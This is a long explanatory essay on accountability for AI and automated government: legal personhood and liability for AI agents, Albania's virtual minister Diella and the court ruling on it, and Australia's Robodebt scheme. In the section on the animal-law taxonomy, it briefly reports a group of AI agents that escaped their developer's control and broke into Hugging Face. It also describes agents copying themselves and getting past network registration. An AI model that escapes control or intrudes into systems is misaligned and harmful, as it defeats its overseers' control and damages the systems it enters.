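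Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) presents an article by Shruti Rajagopalan that traces this arrangement back two thousand years, through Roman corporate bodies, Hindu idols, Islamic endowments and, recently, rivers. In every case, Rajagopalan argues, the legal person has acted through human officeholders whom the law can find, question, prosecute and replace. AI agents reverse the design, because they can act without any legal status and sometimes without an identifiable human in charge. (An Albanian court has found that the country's virtual minister has no legal capacity.)

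To be a useful defendant, an AI system would need at least assets and a representative. The legal philosopher Visa Kurki notes in *The Legal Personhood of Artificial Intelligences* that an AI cannot be liable for damages unless it can own property. The representative would receive the court papers and could be made to explain what happened.

The third requirement is that the AI system has something to lose. In 2026 President Javier Milei of Argentina proposed letting AI agents own and manage companies and bear responsibility for them. The historian Yuval Noah Harari objected that an AI has no money to lose and no body to imprison, according to Marginal Revolution's *Capitalizing untethered AI agents* (2026). AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) answers that an agent with goals needs money and computing power to pursue them, so a court could deter it by threatening to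 take these away, even if it felt nothing. No one has yet shown that such threats would change an AI agent's behaviour.

It is also hard to identify the entity that a court would be threatening with a penalty. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) point out that AI agents can copy themselves, split and merge, and that a single agent may consist of many instances of several models. Confiscating one copy's bank account might not affect the others.

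### A $5 million loss and a $50,000 defendant

In *Of, for, and by the People* (2017), Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant object that legal personhood for AI could protect the people who make and use it from liability. Suppose a software company builds an AI agent to control refrigeration in other firms' warehouses, and registers the agent as a legal person with $50,000 in the bank. The agent makes a bad decision and spoils $5 million worth of vaccines. If only the agent is liable, the owner of the vaccines recovers 1% of the loss, and the software company keeps any fees it has collected.

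The shield would also reduce the company's incentive to prevent the accident. Suppose the chance of the accident was 10%, and a test costing $200,000 would have prevented it. The expected loss was $500,000 (10% of $5 million), so the test was worth the money. But the company had only the agent's $50,000 at stake, an expected loss of $5,000, so skipping the test was cheaper for the company.

Governments have themselves used a separate legal person in this way. The International Tin Council, which belonged to its member states, ran out of money in 1985 while buying tin to support its price. Britain's highest court held that the creditors could not collect from the member states, because the debts were the Council's.

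An agent could be held liable alongside its maker, though the objection assumes that it would replace the maker as the defendant. A lorry driver is a legal person, yet the driver's employer can still be vicariously liable for a crash. The 2017 resolution did not specify whether an electronic person would be liable alongside its maker or instead of it, a distinction that matters greatly to the owner of the vaccines.

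Another reply is to require the agent to hold capital or insurance. If it must carry $5 million of insurance, the owner of the vaccines gets paid. An insurer that understood the risk would also charge about $500,000 to cover an untested agent and far less for a tested one, which would give the company a reason to run the test.

Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026) explains why capital rules for AI entities may fail. Claudio Zucca, of the European Investment Bank, notes that an AI entity costs almost nothing to create. A software company could therefore split its business among 100 agents with $50,000 each. Together they would hold $5 million, but someone harmed by one agent could recover only $50,000. The agents would also run on the same model. If a defect spoiled the stock in every agent's warehouse on the same night, the loss would be $500 million, and an insurer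 could not rely on premiums from unaffected agents because the defect would have affected all of them.

Insurance regulators often require enough capital to survive 99.5% of years. Zucca argues that such a standard can give companies almost no reward for preventing rare, shared failures. A defect that causes losses once in a thousand years might not raise the requirement at all. Zucca would add up the liabilities of all entities under common control, make developers liable for harm from defects in their models, and require them to hold capital against that liability. For companies to take efficient care, developers would have to bear nearly all the loss that deployers cannot pay.

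With that much liability returned to the developer, legal personhood adds little for AI agents whose makers are known. Several lawyers conclude that the law can manage without it. Jason Allen and Florian Gamper reject both AI personhood and the view of AI as a mere tool, and insist that liability must fall on people or existing legal persons, according to Legal Theory Blog's *Allen & Gamper on Artificial Intelligence, Liability and Agency* (2026). In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) observe that courts have always inferred or imputed intent. A court could therefore treat an AI agent's conduct as intentional and attribute it to the people it works for. A paper described by Oxford Law Blogs (2026) proposes that companies owe safety duties directly, so that a victim need not identify an employee at fault.

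### Partial personhood and the Harvard framework

Because these solutions all need somebody to sue, recent proposals for partial personhood are more useful where there may be nobody. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo et al., 2025) treats personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a society can assign separately. For example, an AI agent could have the right to sign contracts and the duty to pay damages without having the right to vote or marry. O'Keefe and colleagues (2025) go less far, proposing that AI agents have legal duties without being persons.

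Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center have a scheme, adapted from medieval English animal law, for deciding which AI systems need such treatment (Farrar, 2026, *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*). English law left most dogs alone, regulated dangerous ones through their owners, tolerated foxes and had wolves killed. The team similarly sorts AI systems by how much risk they pose and whether an accountable owner exists.

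| | Accountable owner | No accountable owner |
|---|---|---|
| **Lower risk** | Pomeranian: New York City's chatbot for business owners, which told them they could take a cut of workers' tips | Fox: an open model that thousands of developers have copied and modified |
| **Higher risk** | Pit bull: a system that helps prioritise emergency patients | Wolf: a network of agents that earn money and create more agents |

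If AI systems are compared to animals, owners pay for the harm done by systems that resemble Pomeranians or pit bulls, and the pit bulls need closer regulation. For systems that resemble foxes, the law might hold a creator liable for releasing a malicious model or being extremely careless, but otherwise responsibility is diffuse. Responsibility is hardest to assign for systems that resemble wolves.

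Seán Boddy and colleagues develop the scheme into a legal proposal in a paper whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Boddy et al. on a Charter of the AI Forest* (2026). An agent with an owner would wear a "digital collar", an identification system that shows what it can do and who is responsible for it. An agent with no identifiable owner could incorporate, which would give it a legal identity, but it would need assets or insurance before it could use the open network. Boddy and colleagues think some of these agents would incorporate voluntarily to get access.

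This depends on network operators being able to keep unregistered agents out, and an agent capable of a serious cyberattack may also be able to get in. The two factors also leave unclear how to treat an agent that has escaped its developer's control when everyone knows who the developer is. Farrar's example of a near-wolf, the group of OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, fits this description. Such an agent is wild in its behaviour but may still have an owner who can pay, which matters more to the victim than how the agent behaves.

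### Bans in American states

Four US states have barred AI personhood by statute: Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee. Idaho's 2022 law, reproduced in Idaho Pressbooks' *Idaho Legislation*, denies personhood to AI, "environmental elements", animals and inanimate objects. North Dakota's ban became law in April 2023, according to Bloomberg Law's *US States Target AI With a Medley of Regulatory Measures* (2023), and Utah's followed in 2024. Tennessee's April 2026 law excludes AI, software and any type of machine from the meaning of "person" in the state's code, according to FastDemocracy's *HB 849* (2025).

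Legislators have introduced related bills in twelve states since 2022. Oklahoma's House passed one by 94 votes to 2, but LegiList's *HB 3546* (2026) shows no action on it after April. Ohio's bill would also declare that AI systems are not conscious, but Trau's *Ohio likely won't pass AI regulations before year ends* (2026) reported in November that the state was unlikely to pass any AI rules in 2026. James's *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (2026) reports that a Kentucky legislator has proposed that AI should not be considered a person and that people should not be able to use it to avoid criminal liability.

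Some sponsors of the bans give religious reasons, but others share the worry of Bryson, Diamantis and Grant. Oklahoma's sponsor wanted to stop companies from shifting responsibility for accidents "onto the AI". The bans have little immediate effect, since AI systems already had no legal personality. They mainly prevent judges from recognising it later, and they would probably block the incorporation that Boddy and colleagues propose. The Regulatory Review's article suggests that such laws should expire after ten years unless legislators renew them.

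A ban also does not settle who pays. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio?* notes that the law already has ways to hold several parties responsible, and that a ban does not clarify them. AI Frontiers points out that the four statutes also do not address companies run by AI. The software company could set up an ordinary subsidiary with $50,000 and appoint a human director who approves whatever the agent recommends, which would leave the owner of the vaccines with much the same problem.

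## Albania's virtual minister and the source of public authority

In September 2025 Edi Rama, the prime minister of Albania, presented a computer program called Diella as the cabinet member in charge of public procurement, the state's buying of goods, services and building work. Ministers can commit public money, and people who never voted for them must accept the result. The case raises the question of where that power comes from and whether software can hold any of it.

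### From website assistant to "minister"

Diella started earlier in 2025 as a digital assistant on e-Albania, the government's website for public services, where it helped people obtain official documents. Its name comes from the Albanian word for sun. It appears on screen as a woman in traditional dress, with the face and voice of the actor Anila Bisha. The state's National Agency for Information Society built it with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI, according to Pérez (2026), in *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción*.

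Rama said that Diella would oversee all public procurement, that bribes and threats would not work on it, and that tenders would be "100 percent free from corruption". Tirana Times' *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis* (2025) reports that several former ministers were in prison or on trial, and that the European Commission had repeatedly named corruption in procurement as an obstacle to Albania's joining the European Union. Rama gave no details about which people would supervise the system or how they would protect it from manipulation.

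Diella's legal status was more modest than the announcement. President Bajram Begaj appointed Rama by decree on 12 September and the cabinet by a second decree on 15 September. Albanian Times' *President signs decrees for Rama's new cabinet and virtual minister* reported that the decrees created a virtual ministry led by an AI "minister". But the cabinet list published by the Albanian Government has sixteen ministers, who swore an oath on the constitution, and Diella is not one of them. Diella appears only in the entry for Rama, who "assumes responsibility for the establishment and functioning" of the virtual ministry. Diella's speech to parliament used Rama's speaking time because he held that responsibility, according to Koha's *"Diella" speaks in the Assembly*. The speech included a complaint that critics had hurt Diella by calling it unconstitutional.

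As far as public reports show, Diella has not decided any tenders. The Constitutional Court later described it as a tool for processing procurement data, which would leave officials to award the contracts. There is therefore no record of results to judge, and the arguments about Diella's legitimacy are mostly about what Rama said it would do.

A year after Diella's launch, the agency that built it was under investigation over an alleged scheme to rig tenders, according to ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026). The allegation concerns the agency's conduct, not the software's, but it matters because the program was promoted for its honesty.

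Bisha went to the Administrative Court in Tirana in February 2026. According to Tirana Times' *Albania’s AI Minister Diella Sued by Actor Over Image Use* (2026), she says her contract allowed the government to use her face and voice for the assistant on e-Albania, and that nobody asked her about a minister. She wants the court to suspend Diella until a final ruling. The government's media agency called the suit "meaningless" but welcomed the chance to settle the matter in court. No outcome appears to have been reported. Bisha is suing the Council of Ministers, a state-owned company, the agency and Rama. Diella is not a defendant, so in practice even a complaint about the virtual minister has to go to people and institutions.

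### The Constitutional Court's ruling

Thirty-nine MPs from the opposition Democratic Party asked the Constitutional Court to strike out the passages about Diella in the two decrees. They argued that the government had created a new ministerial structure and given it powers with no basis in the constitution or law, according to Albanian Daily News' *Albania’s Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn ‘Diella’ Appointment* (2026). On 8 October 2026 a majority of the judges rejected the request.

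Albania's Constitutional Court rejected the opposition's request over the "virtual minister" Diella, but some of the reasoning in its announcement, which Epoka e Re's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e PD-së për ‘ministren virtuale’ Diella* (2026) reproduces, seems to favour the opposition. The judges noted that they had never dealt with AI before. They held that its use cannot change the constitutional and legal order under which people exercise public powers and answer for them, and that a technological tool cannot create, extend, transfer or replace those powers. They derived this from the rule of law and the principle of legality, which requires public bodies to have a legal basis for what they do.

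The members of parliament lost because the court found that it had no jurisdiction over their complaint on any of three possible grounds. The constitution lets the court review normative acts, meaning rules of general application, but the judges thought that the disputed wording affected only the prime minister and created no new powers or structures. The court can also settle disputes over powers between branches of the state. Such a dispute may exist even if the institutions involved deny it, but the members of parliament were neither a party to one nor directly harmed by one. Finally, the court can examine the eligibility and appointment of constitutional officials, including ministers, but the judges found that there was no official to examine, whatever the decrees called Diella.

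The court published its full reasons on 9 November. According to Zëri's *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026), it held that the virtual minister is an AI program without legal capacity, the ability to act independently or rights of its own, so the rules about who may be a minister do not apply to it. The court also held that it is not a ministry, because it has no organisational structure, no assets and no legal responsibility separate from the government's. Aleksi (2026), in *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën”, Kushtetuesja*, reported for the public broadcaster that the court considered the prime minister to have the power to create the platform and found that Diella exercises no public functions. Judges Marsida Xhaferllari and Asim Vokshi dissented and would have struck out the contested passages as unconstitutional.

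The majority's result is awkward because a government might conclude from it that the more defective an appointment is, the safer it is from review. The court could have examined the appointment if Rama had given the job to a person whom the constitution bars from office, but it could not examine this one because he gave the title to something that could not possibly be a minister.

The majority's position is still defensible. If the decrees transferred no power, there was little for a court to annul except a misleading word, and Rama remained as answerable as before. The ruling may also help people who complain about later decisions. If a ministry rejected a company's bid and said that Diella made the decision, the company could cite the Constitutional Court's finding that the program has no power to decide anything, though nobody has tested that argument yet. One Facebook user quoted by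 Tirana Times at the launch predicted that "the stealing will continue, but now the blame will go to Diella". The ruling gives officials no legal support for blaming Diella, but they could still do so in public.

### A chain from the voters

The court's principle fits an old account of legitimacy, in which public decisions bind the people because those decisions can be traced back to the people. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court describes an unbroken chain of legitimation from the people to every official who exercises state power. In Albania, voters elect parliament, parliament supports or dismisses a government, and the government directs procurement officials. Each link is someone who received power under a law and can lose it.

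On this account, Diella has no authority of its own, and an award it helped prepare is as legitimate as the official's power to make it. The account also shows the problem with taking Rama's announcement literally. Tenders are normally run by the body that needs the goods, such as a ministry or a town council. If Diella really decided every tender in the country, and Rama was responsible for Diella, then Rama would have gained control over purchases that the law entrusts to others, which is an odd change to make in a decree appointing a prime minister.

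The weakness of the account is that the chain can be intact and still provide little accountability. An Albanian who objects to how the state awarded one road contract has a single vote, every four years or so, on everything the government has done. *Albania's AI Minister dilemma*, an opinion article by a Tirana editor in European Western Balkans, argues that the country has come to resemble a single-party state, with captured institutions and no independent body able to scrutinise the system. If that is even partly right, the links in the chain are mostly formal. The chain also does not ensure that the official at the end of it thinks about the decision, since someone who signs whatever ranking appears on the screen still has the legal authority to sign it.

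### Better results, and the machine that takes no bribes

Rama's case for Diella relied on results. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the philosopher Joseph Raz offered the best-known account of how good results could give someone authority. His model is an arbitrator whom two people ask to settle a disagreement about a contract. She should base her decision on reasons that already applied to them, such as what they had promised each other, and they should then follow her decision instead of going over those reasons again. Raz holds that the normal way to justify authority over people is to show that they would act better on the reasons that apply to them by following its directives than by relying on their own judgement. This is called the "service conception" because an authority earns its position by serving the people subject to it.

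An official who has to buy ambulances has good reason to get reliable vehicles at a fair price and to ignore the fact that one bidder is her cousin. If she would come closer to doing this by following Diella's ranking, she has a reason to follow it. On Raz's account, authority can vary by person and by subject, so Diella could have authority over this official but not over a colleague who has bought ambulances for twenty years, or over ambulance purchases but not over the design of a hospital.

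Raz also allows the two parties to disregard an arbitrator who took a bribe, because her decision no longer reflects their reasons. Rama's claim that a machine cannot be bribed therefore addresses the right problem. It is literally true of Diella, which has no use for money and no relatives to favour, but the people who write the specifications, supply the data and set the weights can be bribed.

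Suppose company A offers the ambulances for €3.0 million and company B for €3.4 million. Each bid gets a price score, which is the lowest bid divided by the company's own bid, times 100. That gives A 100 points and B about 88. Assessors award A 70 points for quality and B 90. The winner depends on how much weight each score receives:

| Weights | Company A | Company B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
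| 60% price, 40% quality | 88.0 | 88.9 | B |
| 70% price, 30% quality | 91.0 | 88.8 | A |

Both sets of weights look reasonable. If someone at company B can guess the rival bid, they only have to persuade whoever chooses the weights to use 60/40, and the software will correctly calculate that B wins. The article in European Western Balkans also warns that a system may learn favouritism from past awards. According to the article, this would make corruption harder to detect, because the government could present the outcome as a mathematical fact or blame a glitch.

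Diella would not necessarily be worse than the officials whose discretion it was supposed to limit. Software can apply the same weights to every bidder and record each step, and a briber has fewer people to approach. To test whether these benefits outweigh the damage that one corrupt administrator could do to every tender at once, the government could compare the number of bidders, the prices paid and the later cost overruns in tenders run with and without the system, and let outsiders check the data. Until someone makes that comparison, the case that Diella has authority on Raz's terms rests on the government's own forecast of how well it will work.

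Even good figures might not be enough. The philosopher Stephen Darwall objects that a person who would save more sensibly for retirement by obeying a financial expert does not owe the expert obedience just for that reason. Estlund found much the same mistake in the step from expert to boss. Raz has a partial answer, because he accepts that on some matters it is more important for people to decide for themselves than to decide well. How a country spends its taxes is plausibly one of them. Raz also thought that a directive can bind only if it is, or at least purports to be, somebody's view of what its subjects ought to do. A ranking from Diella arguably meets that condition only once an official adopts it as her own.

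### Reasons that the public can assess

A different view is that power over people is legitimate only if they can see and assess the grounds for its use. John Danaher applied this to AI in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), where "algocracy" means government by algorithm. He assumes that a legitimate public procedure must allow people to take part in decisions and understand them, and argues that growing reliance on algorithms threatens both. He distinguishes hiddenness, where people do not know what data a system uses or how it uses them, from opacity, where they could not follow its reasoning even with full access. He considers several remedies, including human review and technology that would improve people's understanding, but doubts that they will be enough.

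So far the problem with Diella is mostly that its workings are hidden, which the government could fix by publishing the criteria, the weights, the tasks the system performs and the names of those who can change any of this. Whether the system would still be opaque after that would depend on the technique. A losing bidder can check the ambulance table with a pocket calculator. If a language model instead chose between two long bids, the bidder could ask it for an explanation and would get a fluent one, but Turpin and colleagues found with multiple-choice questions that such explanations may leave out what determined the choice.

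Seth Lazar argues in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2024) that reasonably competent members of a political community must be able to determine that those with power over it are using that power legitimately and with proper authority. The powerful must therefore be able to explain their decisions, including the computer systems behind them, to the community and not only to the person whose case is at issue. (The section on Robodebt covers what an individual can demand.) A confidential letter to the losing ambulance company would not be enough, because taxpayers are paying for the vehicles and patients will depend on them.

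Rama told the United Nations General Assembly in September 2026 that Albania had created Diella to make public services more accessible and the state more accountable, according to Zëri's *Rama* (2026). By both Lazar's and Bovens's standards, making the state more accountable would require telling Albanians much more about how the system works and giving some forum the power to question Rama about it. Having Diella deliver a speech in the prime minister's speaking time is a poor substitute for these measures.

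It is hard to decide how much understanding public justification should require. Few citizens could assess the purchase of a hospital scanner even if people handled every step, and human officials can conceal improper reasons for an award by giving acceptable ones. Lazar's reference to *reasonably competent* members of the community helps, since auditors, journalists and rival bidders can check decisions for everyone else, but the standard then depends on having auditors and journalists who are free to do so. Publication also creates a problem in procurement, because bidders who know exactly how a system scores them can tailor their bids to the formula.

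Good reasons for a decision also don't give someone the power to make it if nobody granted that power, which was the problem with the unelected chief executive in Loi and Spielkamp's example. A similar objection has come up in Albania. Tirana Times reported that the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change had presented "Diella 2.0" as part of its own work on digital government, and that critics saw this as handing a critical state function to a foreign private organisation.

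Legal authorisation identifies who may decide, which neither good results nor good explanations can do. But it is only a minimum requirement, and the accounts based on results and explanations are more useful for understanding what can go wrong after a lawful office-holder starts using a machine.

### Lawful power, illegitimate automation

In *The Automated Administrative State* (2021), Ryan Calo and Danielle Citron develop one version of this worry about American agencies. They argue that legislatures give agencies wide powers because agencies have expertise and can respond flexibly to new situations. An agency that hands its work to software it does not understand loses those qualities, and with them the reason for accepting its decisions, even though it keeps its legal power.

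In *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024), Jake Stone and Brent Mittelstadt find that philosophers' theories of the state do not transfer easily to automated decisions. Those theories were mostly meant to show whether a state may rule at all, so a state could satisfy them and still be unable to give someone an adequate justification for using a particular system to make a particular decision.

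Suppose the law requires a committee of three to evaluate the quality of each bid in the ambulance tender. Parliament presumably wanted three people to look at the bids, argue about them and be able to defend the result. If they copy Diella's scores without opening the files, the right people have signed the form, but nobody has exercised the judgement the law requires. Many legal systems already prohibit officials from deferring to another person in this way. An official with discretion may take advice, but may not simply act on someone else's orders.

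The Australian case *Pintarich* (2018) shows that a public body can benefit legally from the lack of human judgement in its own procedure. A taxpayer received a letter from the tax office that appeared to accept about A$839,000 in settlement of his debt, including interest. He paid, but the office later said that the letter was a mistake and that he still owed interest. An officer had entered some details into a template, and a computer had produced the text. Two of the three federal judges held that the letter did not bind the office because it did not record a decision, since nobody had gone through the mental process of reaching one. The third judge dissented, warning that the law's idea of a decision had to keep up with automation.

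Critics of this argument can point out that governments have always automated decisions. A pension table fixes payments without anyone's judgement, and most pensioners are glad of it, since a clerk with discretion might treat them worse than their neighbours. The objection holds for rules that leave nothing to weigh. Whether automation undermines a lawful power therefore depends on why the law gave that power to a person. A machine can take over if the purpose was to calculate a sum, but not if it was to have somebody consider the case.

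### What delegation requires

The first requirement is a power that its holder may lawfully delegate. When a legislature gives someone a discretionary power, courts generally presume that this person must exercise it personally. British courts let civil servants act in a minister's name because the minister answers to parliament for them, but it is hard to justify treating a program as a civil servant. Some legislatures have therefore made specific rules for automation. Since 2017 German law has permitted fully automated administrative decisions only where a legal provision allows them and the decision involves no discretion or evaluative judgement. Under a rule like that, Diella could check whether a bid arrived before the deadline but could not award points for quality. Albania's decrees gave no such permission. The Constitutional Court read them as creating no powers at all, so any official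 who wanted to let Diella decide an award would need authority from another law.

A named official must also be responsible for each decision. Australia's social security legislation lets the head of the department use computer programs, under the head's control, to make decisions, and treats every such decision as the head's own. The Albanian decrees similarly make Rama responsible for the virtual ministry, but a prime minister cannot read every tender. A losing bidder needs to be able to question an official who saw the ranking, could have refused it and has to defend the award. That official should also be someone other than Rama, because the head of a government should not be in charge of a check on its corruption. At a conference in Berlin in October 2025, Rama joked that Diella was "very loyal to her father".

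The limits on the system's task should be public and specific enough that someone could notice a breach. They would cover which purchases the system handles, up to what value, and whether it only checks documents or also ranks bids. They would also establish who may change the weights, and forbid changes once a tender has opened. While prosecutors are investigating the agency that built Diella, another body should have to approve any change to the weights. Bisha's contract, as she describes it, is a small example of a limit clear enough to enforce. It permitted an assistant on one website, so when the assistant was given a cabinet title, she could point to the change and sue.

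Finally, those who delegated the power have to be able to take it back. This is legally easy for Diella, since Rama could withdraw the program at any time and parliament could remove Rama, but it gets harder in practice the longer officials rely on a system. A ministry that has not evaluated a bid by hand for five years may have nobody left who knows how, which would make it hard to use its right to switch the software off. To avoid this, it would have to keep some experienced buyers and let them run a share of the tenders without the software. Someone also needs the power to reopen past awards, because switching off a system that has favoured one supplier for a year does not cancel the contracts that supplier already holds.

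## Robodebt and the right to reasons and review

Robodebt is the popular name for an Australian government scheme that ran from July 2015 to November 2019 and used software to find and recover overpaid welfare benefits. The government told the people affected little about how it had worked out what they owed. Most had low incomes and were less able to pay lawyers to find out than a company that loses a tender would be. The software contained no advanced AI. It compared two sets of government records and, where they disagreed, often used a division that anyone could have checked on paper. Accountability failed even though the software was simple enough to understand.

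### How averaging produced false debts

Unemployment benefit in Australia depends on how much a person earns each fortnight. Recipients reported their fortnightly earnings to Centrelink, the welfare agency, while the tax office held yearly totals from employers. Robodebt's software flagged people whose yearly total seemed too high for the earnings they had reported. If a person did not supply better evidence, the software spread the total evenly over the year and recalculated their benefits.

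Suppose a woman earns A$1,300 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and lives on benefits for the other half. Her income for the year is 13 × A$1,300 = A$16,900. The system divides this by 26 and treats her as having earned A$650 in every fortnight, including those for which she correctly reported no income.

In 2017 a single person could earn A$104 a fortnight without losing any unemployment benefit. The benefit then fell by 50 cents for each dollar up to A$254 and by 60 cents for each dollar above that. A fortnightly income of A$650 would therefore have reduced her benefit by A$75 + A$237.60 = A$312.60, which comes to a debt of A$4,063.80 over 13 fortnights. ZDNet's *Federal Court approves AU$112m compensation in settlement for robo-debt failure* reports that the notices also included a 10% recovery fee, which would bring her bill to about A$4,470 even though she owes nothing.

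Averaging gives the right answer for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight. But people often claim benefits because their earnings have stopped or vary from week to week, so the method was least reliable for the people the government used it on.

Before 2015, Centrelink sometimes averaged incomes, but its staff usually tried to get the actual figures from employers first. Under Robodebt this became the recipient's job. A letter asked recipients to confirm or update their income, sometimes for jobs they had left years earlier, and if they did not reply or had lost their payslips, the system could use the average. In practice, recipients had to disprove debts that the government was supposed to prove. Andrew Wilkie (2026), an independent member of parliament, described people trying to "prove their innocence against a system that assumed guilt".

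The Mandarin's *Robodebt failures ‘should have been obvious’ to senior public servants, judge finds* reports that the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. Canberra Daily's *Revealed* (2026) describes the case of Felicity de Somerville, a former nurse who had just finished maternity leave. She had agreed to a payment plan, but in 2017 Centrelink took A$11,500 from her bank account without warning, and she could not then afford medical care for her sick daughter. Some of the people the government pursued died by suicide.

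### How the scheme lasted four years

Social security law tied benefits to what a person had actually earned, and an average does not show that. The Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, had legal advice to this effect in 2014, before the scheme began. The Department of Human Services, which ran Centrelink, went ahead with the proposal. Mark Withnell, a general manager there, told two officials at Social Services in 2015 that the new system would not involve averaging. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford Investigation Report* (2026) concludes that he knew averaging would be central to it.

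People could appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, and some won. From March 2017, tribunal member Terry Carney repeatedly ruled that averaged income could not prove a debt. But the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, and they bound the department only in the individual case. The department neither appealed nor changed the scheme. By not appealing, it avoided a possible public ruling against the scheme at a higher level.

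The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, opened an inquiry in early 2017. Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, left the 2014 legal advice out of the department's first response, according to the National Anti-Corruption Commission. The second response wrongly suggested that the advice concerned a different proposal and that changes to the scheme had removed the need for new legislation.

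Ministers could have asked for legal advice themselves. A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with power to compel evidence, examined the scheme in 2022 and 2023 under Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland. It found that the scheme would probably have ended if the minister Christian Porter had promptly sought advice on its legal basis in early 2017 (The New Daily, 2023). It also found that another minister, Stuart Robert, had publicly defended the accuracy of the debts with statistics "which he knew could not be right".

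Court action stopped the averaging. When Madeleine Masterton sued in 2019, the department recalculated her debt as zero, which left nothing for a judge to decide. A second claimant, Deanna Amato, continued her case after the department dropped her debt too. In September the government's Solicitor-General advised that debts based solely on averages were unlawful, and in November the government conceded Amato's case.

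The accountability process that Bovens describes broke down at two different stages. The Ombudsman could ask questions but got misleading answers, while the tribunal reached sound judgements that had no consequences beyond the individual case. A perfectly transparent algorithm would not have fixed either problem, though a letter showing recipients the calculation would have let many more of them object.

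### Who paid, who was named and who was sanctioned

The government cancelled the A$1.763 billion in debts and agreed to refund what it had collected. In June 2021 the Federal Court also approved a A$112 million settlement of a class action. Lawyers for the recipients reopened that settlement in 2024 because the Royal Commission had uncovered evidence they had not seen when they agreed to it.

A second settlement followed in September 2025. According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025), the government would pay up to A$548.5 million: A$475 million in compensation, up to A$60 million to administer the claims and up to A$13.5 million in legal costs. The court approved the settlement on 23 June 2026. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) reported about 125,000 registered claimants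 and a total cost to the government of more than A$2.4 billion for the scheme. That total appears to include about A$1 billion in cancelled debts the government had never collected. The refunds and the two settlements come to roughly A$1.4 billion.

The notice proposed setting aside A$403.55 million for claims, or about A$3,200 per registered claimant, and A$71.25 million for Omni Bridgeway, the company that financed the case. Caulfield (2026) reported in *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout* that Omni Bridgeway later took the dispute over its share to an appeals court. Claimants who choose an individual assessment can seek up to A$50,000 for personal injury, including psychiatric illness. They will wait longest, since Services Australia expects those payments to start in mid-2028, according to its page *New robodebt class action settlement*.

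The 2025 settlement contains no admission of liability, and taxpayers bear the whole cost. The headnote to Beach's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026) refers to a "fiasco in public administration" and "ministerial incompetence". It also mentions misfeasance in public office, a civil wrong that requires that an official knew an act was unlawful or was reckless about whether it was. Because the parties settled, that claim will not go to trial.

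The Royal Commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission: the former prime minister Scott Morrison, who was social services minister when the scheme began, and the senior officials Kathryn Campbell, Catherine Halbert, Annette Musolino, Wilson and Withnell. The anti-corruption commission at first declined to investigate, arguing that it could not impose sanctions and that the Royal Commission had already fully explored their conduct (Curtis, *National Anti-Corruption Commission drops investigation into six robodebt bureaucrats*). It reconsidered after its inspector criticised how it had handled a conflict of interest, and began an investigation in April 2025.

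The National Anti-Corruption Commission published its report on 11 March 2026. It found that Withnell had engaged in serious corrupt conduct by misleading the Department of Social Services, and Wilson by misleading the Ombudsman. It found that the other four had not engaged in corrupt conduct. It was not satisfied that Withnell had meant to mislead Cabinet's spending committee, since colleagues may have persuaded him by then that the scheme needed no new law. The Royal Commission had found that Morrison allowed Cabinet to be misled. Morrison (2026) wrote in *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct* that the new report cleared him of that allegation.

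Neither Withnell nor Wilson will face prosecution on these findings. Both made important admissions during the investigation, but the law bars prosecutors from using them in a criminal trial, and the National Anti-Corruption Commission thought the remaining evidence too weak to prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt. The law protects witnesses in this way because those who risk prison have good reason to say as little as possible. The public learned more about what the two officials knew, but prosecutors lost evidence that might have convicted them.

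In a separate inquiry, the Australian Public Service Commission's *Centralised Code of Conduct Inquiry Taskforce* reported in 2024 that 12 people had breached the public service's code of conduct 97 times. It named two former department heads, Campbell and Renée Leon, who accounted for 25 of the breaches. Both had left the public service, so they could not be fined or demoted, but they must disclose the findings if they seek government work, according to ACOSS, which represents welfare organisations. These formal consequences were lighter than those for four less senior people who still worked there, who received penalties such as fines, demotions and reprimands, according to SBS. The published summaries did not name those four.

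No minister appears to have received a formal penalty. Voters removed the government in May 2022, but they were voting on many issues, so the result cannot show what they thought of one welfare scheme. Many people contributed to Robodebt, but it left no responsibility gap, because investigators identified particular people who had withheld or misrepresented specific facts. No single body had both the evidence and the power to penalise them.

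### When a credit score is itself a decision

European Union law gives people rights that might have exposed Robodebt sooner. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Organisations may make such decisions only if a contract requires them, a law with suitable safeguards authorises them, or the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the person can insist on human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

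The word "solely" seems to leave a loophole, because an organisation can have a computer produce a score and a person sign the letter. The EU's Court of Justice addressed a version of this problem in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score. SCHUFA told the applicant the score and outlined its method but would not reveal how it weighted the facts. It argued that it only supplied information and that the bank made the decision.

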